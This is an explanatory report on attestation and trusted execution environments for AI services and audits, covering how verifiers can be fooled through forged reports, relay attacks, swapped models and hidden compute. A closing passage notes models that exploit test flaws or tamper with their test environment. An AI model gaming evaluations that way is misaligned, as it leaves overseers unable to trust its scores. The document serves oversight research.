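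The severity scores don't settle this. TEE.fail probably has no score because chipmakers exclude physical attacks, so the missing score is little evidence of how much damage it can do. The Cocos flaw also depends on a stolen key, so an attacker would first need something like Fabricked to get it. Meta's original design was weaker in this respect because an attacker could relay an attestation without a stolen key. Interception is hard for an outsider but much easier for the operator hosting the TEE, who already controls its network.

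Van Lare's alternative is to attest the TEE first, give it a secret, and use that secret to set up the connection. A machine that never passed attestation would have no secret to present. This avoids the timing problem but still relies on the TEE to keep the secret, and an attacker could use a forged report to get the secret from the service.

### When the operator is the party being checked

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks on the memory bus from the threats their trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to stop. Intel applies this exclusion to *TEE.fail* (2025), as it did to WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD plans no mitigation.

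This position is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or other tenants in a guarded data center. A remote intruder can't install a circuit board, and a cloud company has good commercial reasons to keep its own staff from doing so. But guards don't remove the risk entirely. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest technicians, devices planted during shipping and governments that compel access.

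Attestation is much less reassuring when the operator is the party being checked. A model provider that owns its servers can open them whenever it likes, and it employs the people who guard them. A customer who uses attestation to check that the provider still runs the evaluated model can't also assume that the provider would never tamper with the hardware.

Many verifiers accept a report from any genuine chip with the right measurements, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and impersonate a service running in a guarded building elsewhere. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes this weakness in Contrast, where someone who could intercept the traffic and forge reports from any one TEE machine in their possession could impersonate a protected service. The entry labels the flaw critical but scores it 7.4, which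 is in the "high" range.

Customers may not know about the exclusion. Wombatech (2025) reports that none of the chipmakers states it prominently, and that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network. Those servers are often in remote places where physical access is a main threat.

### Proof of location and lists of approved chips

After TEE.fail, some services began requiring evidence, often called proof of location or proof of cloud, that a TEE was in a trusted data center. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such evidence for confidential VMs. A cloud company might, for instance, certify a key in a separate security chip in each server, and the verifier could require that chip's signature along with the usual report.

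This would help most when the model provider rents its machines from an independent cloud company. A provider that wanted to deceive its customers would then need the cloud company's help, because it would have no access to the hardware. If the provider runs its own data center, the proof would show only that the machine is in a building that belongs to the party under suspicion.

A stricter option is to accept reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Trail of Bits rated it a high-severity problem that Meta's service accepted reports from machines that weren't Meta's. Meta added controls on which processors it trusts and began publishing the identities of authorized hosts in external logs. An attacker with a server at home would then fail the check, even with a key extracted from a genuine chip. But Meta decides which machines are authorized, so authorization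 doesn't show that Meta hasn't tampered with them.

Someone also has to update the list as servers fail and new ones arrive. An evaluator could have an independent inspector examine and seal the servers before adding their processors to the list. The seals would have to reveal even brief physical access, because DDRop takes only minutes to install.

### Stronger encryption and several TEEs

Better memory encryption would deal with the problem more directly. If the same data produced different ciphertext each time it was written, an attacker couldn't build TEE.fail's dictionary. This alone wouldn't stop DDRop, because a valid old block could still decrypt after a dropped write. The processor would also need a trustworthy record of which version of each block is current.

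Keeping such a record for a terabyte of memory takes extra storage and time, and Chuang and colleagues call for more research on how to do it at that scale. Intel has told them that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so customers would have to wait for new hardware. Any provider still using old servers would remain exposed.

Another option is to use several TEEs, preferably from different chipmakers and run by different operators. A participant in the forum discussion *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* argued that SGX systems shouldn't rely on the security of a single machine unless they can reliably limit who has physical access to it.

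How much this helps depends on what the TEEs are protecting. Suppose that attackers have a 5 percent chance of compromising each of three independent TEEs. If a customer accepts an answer only when all three agree, the attackers have to compromise all of them, and the chance of that is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 1 in 8,000. If each TEE also holds a readable copy of the weights, compromising any one of them is enough to steal the model. The chance of that is

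$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14,$$

nearly three times the risk with a single TEE. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose nodes share one master key. By extracting a private key from one node's enclave, they could obtain the master key and break the confidentiality of the whole network.

Splitting the weights so that no single TEE holds all of them would reduce the risk of theft, but the machines would have to exchange data for every token. Comparing answers is simpler, although it takes about three times as much computing and the verifier has to allow for rounding differences between machines that have not been tampered with. The calculation also assumes that the servers are independent. If all three belonged to the same provider, that provider could tamper with all of them without an outsider to stop it.

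## Attested AI services and what their proofs cover

Several companies offer AI services that use attestation to show users that nobody, including the company, can read their prompts. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta, Google and Cohere later launched services with similar aims. All four set out to protect privacy, so their attestation covers the weights, instructions and settings that shape the answer less thoroughly than the software that handles the prompt.

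### What an Apple device checks

An iPhone, iPad or Mac runs small AI models itself and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which at first ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens before a request leaves the device:

1. The device prepares a request containing the prompt, its choice of model and the settings for running that model.
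2. A load balancer offers the device a few servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, because another company's relay hides the device's internet address and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
3. The device checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the machine, and its attestation report. The measurements have to match a software release in a public transparency log.
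4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can decrypt it.

Apple also tried to shut out its own administrators. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, and they run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can add code while a server is running. Only a fixed set of records and statistics can leave the machine, so administrators can't turn on general logging during an outage. The server deletes a user's data after answering and generates new disk encryption keys every time it restarts.

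Some settings can still change between restarts. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the contents page of Apple's security guide for PCC. The page lists settings that operators can update at runtime and files that Apple distributes from the cloud "to manage node behavior." These could all be harmless operational settings, or some could affect a model's answers.

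Unlike AMD and Intel, Apple includes physical attacks in its threat model. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again at the data center while an outside observer watches. Requests reach the load balancer without the sender's identity, so an attacker who compromises one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This anonymity would also make it hard for Apple to give one customer a different model, a substitution that outside tests easily miss. A malicious server could still treat requests differently based on the words in the prompt.

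Apple makes the chips, issues the certificates, runs the service and writes the program on the phone that does the checking. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open alternative. Its main objection to Apple's design is that the party running a service shouldn't also vouch for it.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would go to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. On these servers, attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two independent vendors, so a signing key stolen from one Intel server shouldn't be enough to impersonate PCC. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview, so early users may have had fewer of them.

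### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Typically, the operator combines the hashes of all the entries into one summary hash. Changing an old entry changes the summary, so anyone who saved an earlier summary can detect the change.

Apple's log records the measurements of each release's code. Since Apple devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log, Apple would have to log a spying version of PCC before using it, and the entry would stay there as evidence. This deters Apple only if the attestation is genuine and the phone actually checks it against the log. Apple could weaken the check in a software update, although researchers can examine the phone's software too.

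Logging a release doesn't mean anyone has reviewed it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A phone could therefore trust a release for weeks before outsiders could inspect it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes Mac tools that let researchers check that the log is consistent, download each release, run it in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple has also published the source code of several important components, including the phone's attestation checker and the program that filters server logs. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

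The tools run demonstration models. A researcher can use them to look for ways PCC might leak a prompt, but not to measure how often Apple's production models refuse harmful requests.

### Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing runs WhatsApp features such as summaries and writing suggestions on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The WhatsApp app checks the attestation report and compares its measurements with a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains.

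Meta logs more of the served system than the other services do. Besides the programs, it logs the weights, the system prompts, a list of withdrawn releases and the identities of authorized servers. The attestation includes proof that the items in use are in the log. Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can examine the programs. Meta keeps the weights and prompts private, so outsiders have only the hashes of those items.

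Log entries also expire, after weeks for the base software and months for models, and phones reject any release on the withdrawn list. These measures guard against someone starting an old, faulty version that still has a valid measurement. But Cloudflare's log is a simple list without the usual tree of hashes, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare more to run it honestly.

Before the launch, Trail of Bits found several ways to change what the servers did while the attestation remained valid. The servers loaded a configuration file after the measurement, and a dishonest employee could have used it to run extra code on them. The hypervisor also supplied an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which could have included fake devices able to read the virtual machine's memory. The app took the firmware version from the attestation report instead of from AMD's signed certificate, so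 compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version.

Meta fixed all three. It fully resolved 16 of the audit's 28 findings before launch and partly resolved four, leaving eight minor ones. (The relay attacks on attested connections are a separate problem.)

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones, such as transcript summaries (Google, *Private AI Compute*). The phone doesn't check an attestation report. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, explains what happens instead.

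The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key service uses the matching private key only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

This protects users against a rogue administrator but gives them no way to check on Google. Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data could be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so," for example by having Borg Prime approve altered software. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs that do the computing, and a hardware maker could design its chips to copy the data.

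Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a public ledger. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases, so the main outside check at launch was a review. The reviewers spent 100 working days on it but didn't assess the underlying AMD platform. For some claims, they had to rely on Google's word or watch a demonstration over a shared screen.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

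Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault to businesses that want a dedicated copy of its models. The encrypted version, which launched in September 2026, uses AMD or Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The customer runs a small program called a proxy on her own machines. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the proxy sends nothing until it has verified the deployment.

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce and checks the processor's report itself, and an NVIDIA service helps it check the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token, so the customer has to trust Intel's verdict. Intel offers proof on request that its service ran unmodified code, but the proof consists of SGX reports, which TEE.fail showed how to forge.

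Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, found it unclear at launch whether the check happened once at startup or for every request. Cohere says that the proxy checks before each session and that every response comes with a certificate the customer's software can verify.

### What each service attests

The table shows how much of the served system each company says its attestation covers.

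| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | Private AI Compute | Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple servers; on Google Cloud, Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs | Processor TEEs; Google's own TPUs | AMD or Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs |
| Serving code | Yes, against a public log | Yes, against a public log | Yes, but Google does the checking | Yes, against signed public policies |
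| Weights | Protected from tampering; public measurement not stated | Hash logged, weights private | Not stated | Not stated |
| System prompt | Not stated | Hash logged, prompt private | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sampling settings | The device sends them; attestation not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Filters | Not stated | Thresholds and a database for "integrity checks" logged | Filter software yes, rules not stated | Not stated |
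| Who checks | The user's device | The user's phone | Google | The customer's proxy, with help from NVIDIA and sometimes Intel |

A service may still protect an item marked "Not stated." For example, Cohere's attestation covers the "inference workload." Changing the model would change the measurement if that workload includes the weights, but might not if it loads them separately. Attesting weights is clearly practical, because Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a commercial service that fixes the hashes of the weights, the firmware and the virtual machine.

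### Reproducible builds

A log can stop an operator from hiding a malicious release, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that the log's hashes provide little assurance until someone has inspected the programs they identify.

Inspecting a compiled program is slow because machine instructions are hard for people to read. Source code is much easier to review, but the reviewer needs to know that the running program came from that source. With a reproducible build, the company publishes the source and the exact tools and settings for compiling it, and removes anything that would vary between builds, such as the time of compilation. The reviewer compiles the program herself, hashes the result and compares the hash with the measurement in the log. If they match, what she learned from the source applies to the program on the server.

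Apple publishes every finished program but only part of the source, so researchers can inspect the running software but can't rebuild it. For Private AI Compute, Google initially published only hashes, which show that a program has changed but not how.

Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem in Meta's Private Processing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum essay from late 2025, quotes the explanation that changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta had made progress by April 2026 but hadn't made everything reproducible.

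Cohere says its code is open source and reproducible, but Kerner reported at launch that the company was still planning to open the full serving stack. An independent rebuild that produced the same measurements would confirm Cohere's claim.

An open design can add little delay. *OpenPcc* presents an open-source prototype that ran Llama 3 8B on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. For each request, the added protections took less than a tenth as long as the GPU's work.

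Weights have no real equivalent of a reproducible build. Retraining a large model would be very expensive and would probably produce different weights, and reading billions of numbers reveals little about how a model will behave. The practical way to inspect weights is to run the model and test its answers, so a hash of the weights means little until someone has evaluated the model it identifies.

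### Attested privacy and attested behavior

A service can prove that nobody reads users' prompts, but that doesn't prove it runs the model an evaluator tested. If Meta replaced the model that summarizes WhatsApp messages with one that invents details more often, it would log the new weights, phones would accept the new servers, and the messages would stay as private as before. A researcher watching the log would know that the weights had changed, but without a copy to test, she could learn the effect only by comparing summaries on her own phone.

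If the log didn't cover the weights or the system prompt, she might not know that either had changed. A prompt edit like the ones that embarrassed xAI wouldn't break a promise about privacy, so a company that cares only about that promise has little reason to attest its prompts.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple approves servers for PCC and found that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 through April 2026. Every server had to pass five checks before it got a certificate. But EY expressly gave no opinion on "the performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services. It also restricts who may rely on its report, so the report gives ordinary iPhone users little formal assurance even about the servers.

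Phones and proxies check the serving code automatically, and auditors occasionally check the design or the company's procedures. For three of the four services, outsiders appear to have no way to check which weights or system prompt produced an answer. Phones using Private Processing can confirm that Meta logged both, but a customer would still need to know whether anyone had evaluated that combination.

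### Misuse that the operator can't see

A company that can't read prompts can't see people misusing its model and can't easily tell when the model is malfunctioning. Privacy rules hampered Anthropic's search for its 2025 serving bugs, and a fully private service would make such an investigation harder.

Google's safety modules check responses inside the TEE before sending them back. Meta runs classifiers inside Private Processing and disguises even the amount of traffic to them, because the amount could reveal their results. A classifier could therefore block a harmful answer without Meta knowing.

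This leaves gaps that an ordinary service can cover. With anonymous credentials, Apple, Google and Meta can limit how many requests someone makes, but can't easily ban a person for what the requests contain. The services also don't keep requests after answering them, so someone could split a harmful project into many harmless-looking questions without any filter checking them together. These gaps hardly matter for summaries of a family chat, but matter more for open-ended conversations. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* covers a WhatsApp feature that now offers such conversations.

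OpenAI has said it wants to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even it can't read them, but it proposes an exception for safety. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, could reach a small team of human reviewers. The forum essay quotes this plan and argues that these limits probably wouldn't hold, because a company that can see messages meeting certain criteria can later widen the criteria. It suggests that private services publish verifiable counts of how often they make such exceptions.

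Attestation could help enforce the limits. If the measurement covered the criteria, the company couldn't widen them without leaving a record in the log. But a hash of secret criteria would show only that they had changed, and publishing the criteria would show abusers what to avoid. A sudden jump in the counts after a change would suggest that the company had begun sending many more conversations to its reviewers.

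Another proposal is to monitor the software instead of the conversations. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers using this kind of hardware to make it impossible to run dangerous software undetected. Without reading anyone's prompts, a regulator might learn that a data center was running a forbidden model, but the monitoring wouldn't reveal misuse of a permitted one.

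## Evaluations run inside attested hardware

A customer who could check the hash of the weights behind every answer would still need a test result for those weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to provide one. An auditor tests the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs the score together with a hash of the weights. Another TEE then serves the same weights to customers and attaches a proof to each answer.

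### From the test to the answer

Four parties take part. The auditor writes a test, made up of code and questions, and agrees on it with a regulator, who is the only other person to see it. The model provider shows its weights to no one. Users want to know that the model answering them is the one that took the test. The protocol, developed at the University of Cambridge, works as follows:

1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the provider first makes a smaller version. The provider checks a TEE's attestation report, encrypts the model with a public key from the report and uploads it. The TEE rounds the weights to fewer bits, hashes both versions and signs a statement that one came from the other.
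2. For the audit, a new TEE receives the encrypted model from the provider and the encrypted code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, an enclosed area that keeps the model's code and the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
3. The test produces a single overall score. The TEE signs a statement linking this score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
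4. To serve the model, another TEE downloads the signed statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation report. The provider uploads the model again, and the TEE stops if the hash is wrong. The user encrypts a prompt for this TEE and gets back an answer with its own signed statement.

Let $M$ be the full model, $M_q$ the rounded one, $AC$ and $AD$ the audit's code and data, $R$ the score, $p$ a prompt and $x$ the answer. The signed statements are then

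$$M \to M_q, \qquad (M_q, AC, AD) \to R, \qquad (M, p) \to (x, R).$$

Each attestation links a computation's inputs to its outputs. A user can follow the attestations from the answer she received back to the evaluation without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

The chain is weakest when the provider audits the rounded version of the model and serves the full one, which the protocol allows. The user would know that the audited version was made from the model answering her, but not that the two behave alike. Zahran and colleagues found that rounding to 4 bits can partly undo tampering, so an audit of a 4-bit version could make the full model look safer than it is.

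Publishing only one score keeps the questions secret and limits how much of the weights malicious test code can leak. It also hides which questions the model got wrong, so readers can't tell whether two models with the same score failed in different ways.

### Goals and threat model

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for the design:

- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
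- Audit verifiability: a result belongs to one approved version of the test.
- Confidentiality: the weights stay secret from the auditor, and the test stays secret from the provider, who could otherwise train the model to pass it.
- Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the TEE's software, the model and the test, and can check how the software was built.
- Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
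- Output verifiability: users can confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

Statelessness could be awkward for a large service. The design starts a fresh TEE for each user session, and copying even a small model into the prototype took up to two minutes. A provider would have to keep spare TEEs ready and couldn't save money by batching different users' requests.

The threat model has two kinds of attacker. One controls the network and can read, change, fake or block messages, though the design isn't meant to prevent blocking. The other has physical access or administrative control and can copy the machine's memory, restore an old state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

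Against the second attacker, Schnabl and colleagues rely on the TEE's isolation and memory encryption. Attacks such as TEE.fail and Fabricked have since shown that this is too optimistic for Intel and AMD hardware. A provider able to forge reports could publish any score it liked. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks.

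The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon both supplies the trusted hardware and runs the cloud. This is reasonable if the model provider and the auditor have no ties to Amazon. If Amazon audited its own models this way, it would also be vouching for the integrity of the audit.

### What the prototype cost

Nitro Enclaves run models on ordinary processors, without GPUs, so the researchers chose a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarization test, and ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that includes some jailbreak attempts. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside the enclave on four and eight processor cores, and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

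| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

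The enclave didn't cause the lower accuracy. The two setups without an enclave scored about the same, and with 500 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50 percent by about 2.2 points. The researchers attribute the gap between these setups and the GPU to the 4-bit weights and a different context size (how much text the model can take in at once). Part of the gap came from answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4 percent.

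The toxicity scores are too close to show a difference between the enclave and the GPU. The enclave scored 2.4 percent and the GPU 2.6 percent, or about 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. Attestation proves how a score was obtained, but it doesn't make an estimate from a small sample more precise.

The extra cost has two parts, which multiply:

$$\frac{2.61}{0.12} \approx 21.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5.80}{2.61} \approx 2.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{5.80}{0.12} \approx 48.$$

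Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU made each token 21.7 times as expensive, and adding the enclave multiplied that cost by another 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as the prototype's cost relative to GPU inference, but that figure leaves out the enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent. Most of its added cost came from renting a machine twice as large, because the enclave can't use all of the machine's cores.

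An audit that used a million tokens would cost $58 and take a little over six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. An auditor could probably accept this for a test that runs once per release. But that speed would make the fourth step useless for a chat service, because 1.84 tokens per second is little more than one word a second.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using confidential GPUs might cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. Later measurements suggest the overhead can be far smaller.

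### Pour Demain's test with access to activations

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, wants outside evaluators to be able to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that tests of a model's answers can miss risks that its internals would reveal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

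Providers hesitate to let evaluators read a model's activations because these may reveal trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an architecture similar to Pour Demain's. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the evaluator can read certain internal signals through an interface but cannot access the weights, and separate controls limit how much data can leave. The paper describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but the interface as a design that still has to be built and tested.

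Pour Demain tried part of this in 2026 on a platform run by Tinfoil. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and captured activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The test showed that the method could handle a large model, but it didn't put a real secret at risk because GLM-5.1's weights are public.

The published measurements come from Tinfoil, which sells the platform. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an overhead of 33 to 38 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary inference. The detailed results show 33.4 percent for GLM-5.1, and the 38 percent appears to be for a second, unnamed model.

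| Slowdown from confidential mode | GLM-5.1 | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, without vllm-lens | Not given | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with vllm-lens | 33.4% | 38.3% |

The difference comes from how the processor and the GPU communicate. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions to produce one token, and sending them one at a time is slow. A feature called CUDA Graphs records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction for each token. But vllm-lens runs small programs that copy out the activations after each layer, and a replayed recording skips those programs, so the tool has to turn the recordings off. In confidential mode, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but encryption slows its communication with the processor. Turning off the recordings makes this slowdown worse because the processor has to send many more instructions.

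Turning off the recordings accounts for nearly all of the extra overhead, since it slowed the second model by 33.1 percent even without the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings on for every layer that the evaluator isn't examining.

These percentages understate the full slowdown from looking inside the model, because both the confidential and unprotected runs had the recordings off. For the second model, an unprotected run with vllm-lens took about 3.5 times as long as ordinary inference, and a confidential run with vllm-lens took about 4.9 times as long. Most of the delay would therefore remain even if an evaluator had an unprotected copy of the weights.

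The loss for ordinary inference can also exceed 5 to 7 percent. A paper published by Phala, another confidential computing company, reports a loss of 13 to 22 percent on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. The loss reached 25 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The faster GPU spends less time computing, so delays in moving data take up a larger share of the total time. Both companies sell this technology, so the higher figures are more believable than the lower ones.

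### Trials by frontier labs and government institutes

The published trials involving frontier labs and government institutes are all pilots. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running secret benchmarks inside TEEs. Later that year, the UK AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) and Anthropic tried the idea with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the enclave produced certificates showing it had run only code that both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the biology questions were public too. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't achieve the main goal of protecting two organizations'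 real secrets.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first of its kind. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, tested the model with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content harmful in Singapore.

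*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which each party checks the enclave's attestation report, uploads its material and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs only what both have approved. Code that contains trade secrets is difficult to review this way, so the paper proposes letting each party black out parts of its code while a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, cannot send the auditor's prompts to Google.

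The trial didn't fully achieve this. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that weren't on any open list, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same measurement, because the build required private signing keys. Google, which supplied the model and the cloud, also ran the service that signed and verified the report attesting that the enclave was genuine.

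The trial required AVERI to trust Google less than the ordinary API would have, because Google could read prompts sent through the API. The trial was much weaker as evidence about the public service, because Trask and colleagues report no scores and describe no way for a customer to check whether the weights in the enclave are the ones behind Gemini's API. Beers and Toner had already listed the risk that a company could replace an audited model with an unaudited one as a problem that future versions of OpenMined's system could address.

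So far, trials with frontier labs have kept tests and weights secret but haven't linked a test result to a service. The Cambridge prototype made that link, but for a small open model. No published case combines the secrecy with the link. Trask and colleagues say computing costs are no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort. Companies also have to agree to take part. OpenMined's system lets the model owner reject any proposed test, so Beers and Toner recommend laws that would require companies to allow important research.

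### The case for using TEEs in AI oversight

Governments might also want to check every model in a data center, perhaps to enforce a treaty. An essay by Gloria Z for the technical governance fellowship at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that TEEs could make this possible without mass surveillance. (The essay doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.)

An auditor could check servers much as a phone using Private Processing does. If the law required every request to pass through certain filters, age checks or logging, she could confirm that the measured software contained them.

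The essay's strongest argument is that companies are already building private AI services to meet customer demand, and those services need most of the same parts. Regulators could add their requirements to this equipment instead of persuading companies to install something expensive that has no other use. But Gloria Z expects companies to stop well short of what a treaty would need, since an ordinary product gains little from protection against a hostile government.

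Under a treaty, the inspected party might be a state that owns the chips and has influence over their manufacturer. Manufacturers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA could forge attestation reports because they certify the keys that sign them. A country is unlikely to accept this risk if all the manufacturers are in a rival country. The essay describes the difficulty of inspecting hardware as the biggest problem. It recommends open chip designs, such as OpenTitan, although outsiders would still have trouble checking what a factory actually made.

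Another problem is computing power that nobody reports. An attestation report describes one virtual machine, but the hypervisor can start a second one on the same server with a different model and no filters. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and its owner secretly uses 1 percent of them. Those 100 GPUs would reach $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in

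$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 116 days. Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring power use and network traffic. They could also demand a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Gloria Z thinks a combination of such checks might work but says nobody has a settled design.

### Changes that a wider measurement would catch

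Even if the hardware works perfectly, nobody forges a report, and a customer can confirm that the model she is using has the same weights the auditor tested, the provider could still have changed the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters or the tools available to the model.

In the Cambridge design, the proof attached to each answer identifies the weights and the user's prompt, while the attestation report covers the TEE's software. If the provider also hashed its own instructions and settings, both during the audit and while serving customers, an edit like the one made to Grok's instructions in May 2025 would make the hashes differ. The provider would have to hash the final version of everything. The MIRI essay warns that a company might hash the weights before rounding them, in which case two models that behave differently could have the same hash.

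This would also show how little a single score covers, since xAI's chatbot and reply bot have separate prompts and would each need their own audit. Hashing the tools doesn't guarantee that they return the same content. When Grok 4 picked up its "MechaHitler" surname from the web, its weights, prompt and tools could all have matched an audited version.

Updates would be just as visible, but the updated model would have no score until someone tested it. A provider could run the same approved test automatically before every release, which would avoid most of the legal work and code review. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests hardware that could also prove that certain tests ran at regular intervals during training.

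Frequent testing would let providers cheat by putting many versions of a model through a secret test and releasing the one with the best score, even if that score was due to luck. Trask and colleagues cite a lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. A transparency log would discourage this if it recorded every attempt. But the Cambridge design doesn't protect against blocked messages, so whoever runs the server might cut the connection before a bad score reached the log. The auditor would still know that the test had started, because she has to upload the questions each time.

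### Weak tests and models that recognize them

Running a poor test in attested hardware doesn't make it a good test. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It also says that its prompts are artificial and that results can differ considerably from a model's actual behavior. Under the Cambridge design, users can't read the questions, so they have to rely on the regulator to reject a test that is too easy.

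A model can also get a good score by exploiting a mistake in the test, such as a shortcut that the scoring program accepts. The US standards agency NIST calls this evaluation cheating. A TEE would run the faulty test as written and sign the inflated score. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could catch a model that tampers with its test environment, because the hash would no longer match. But an ordinary startup measurement wouldn't change, so the TEE would need to keep checking its software during the test.

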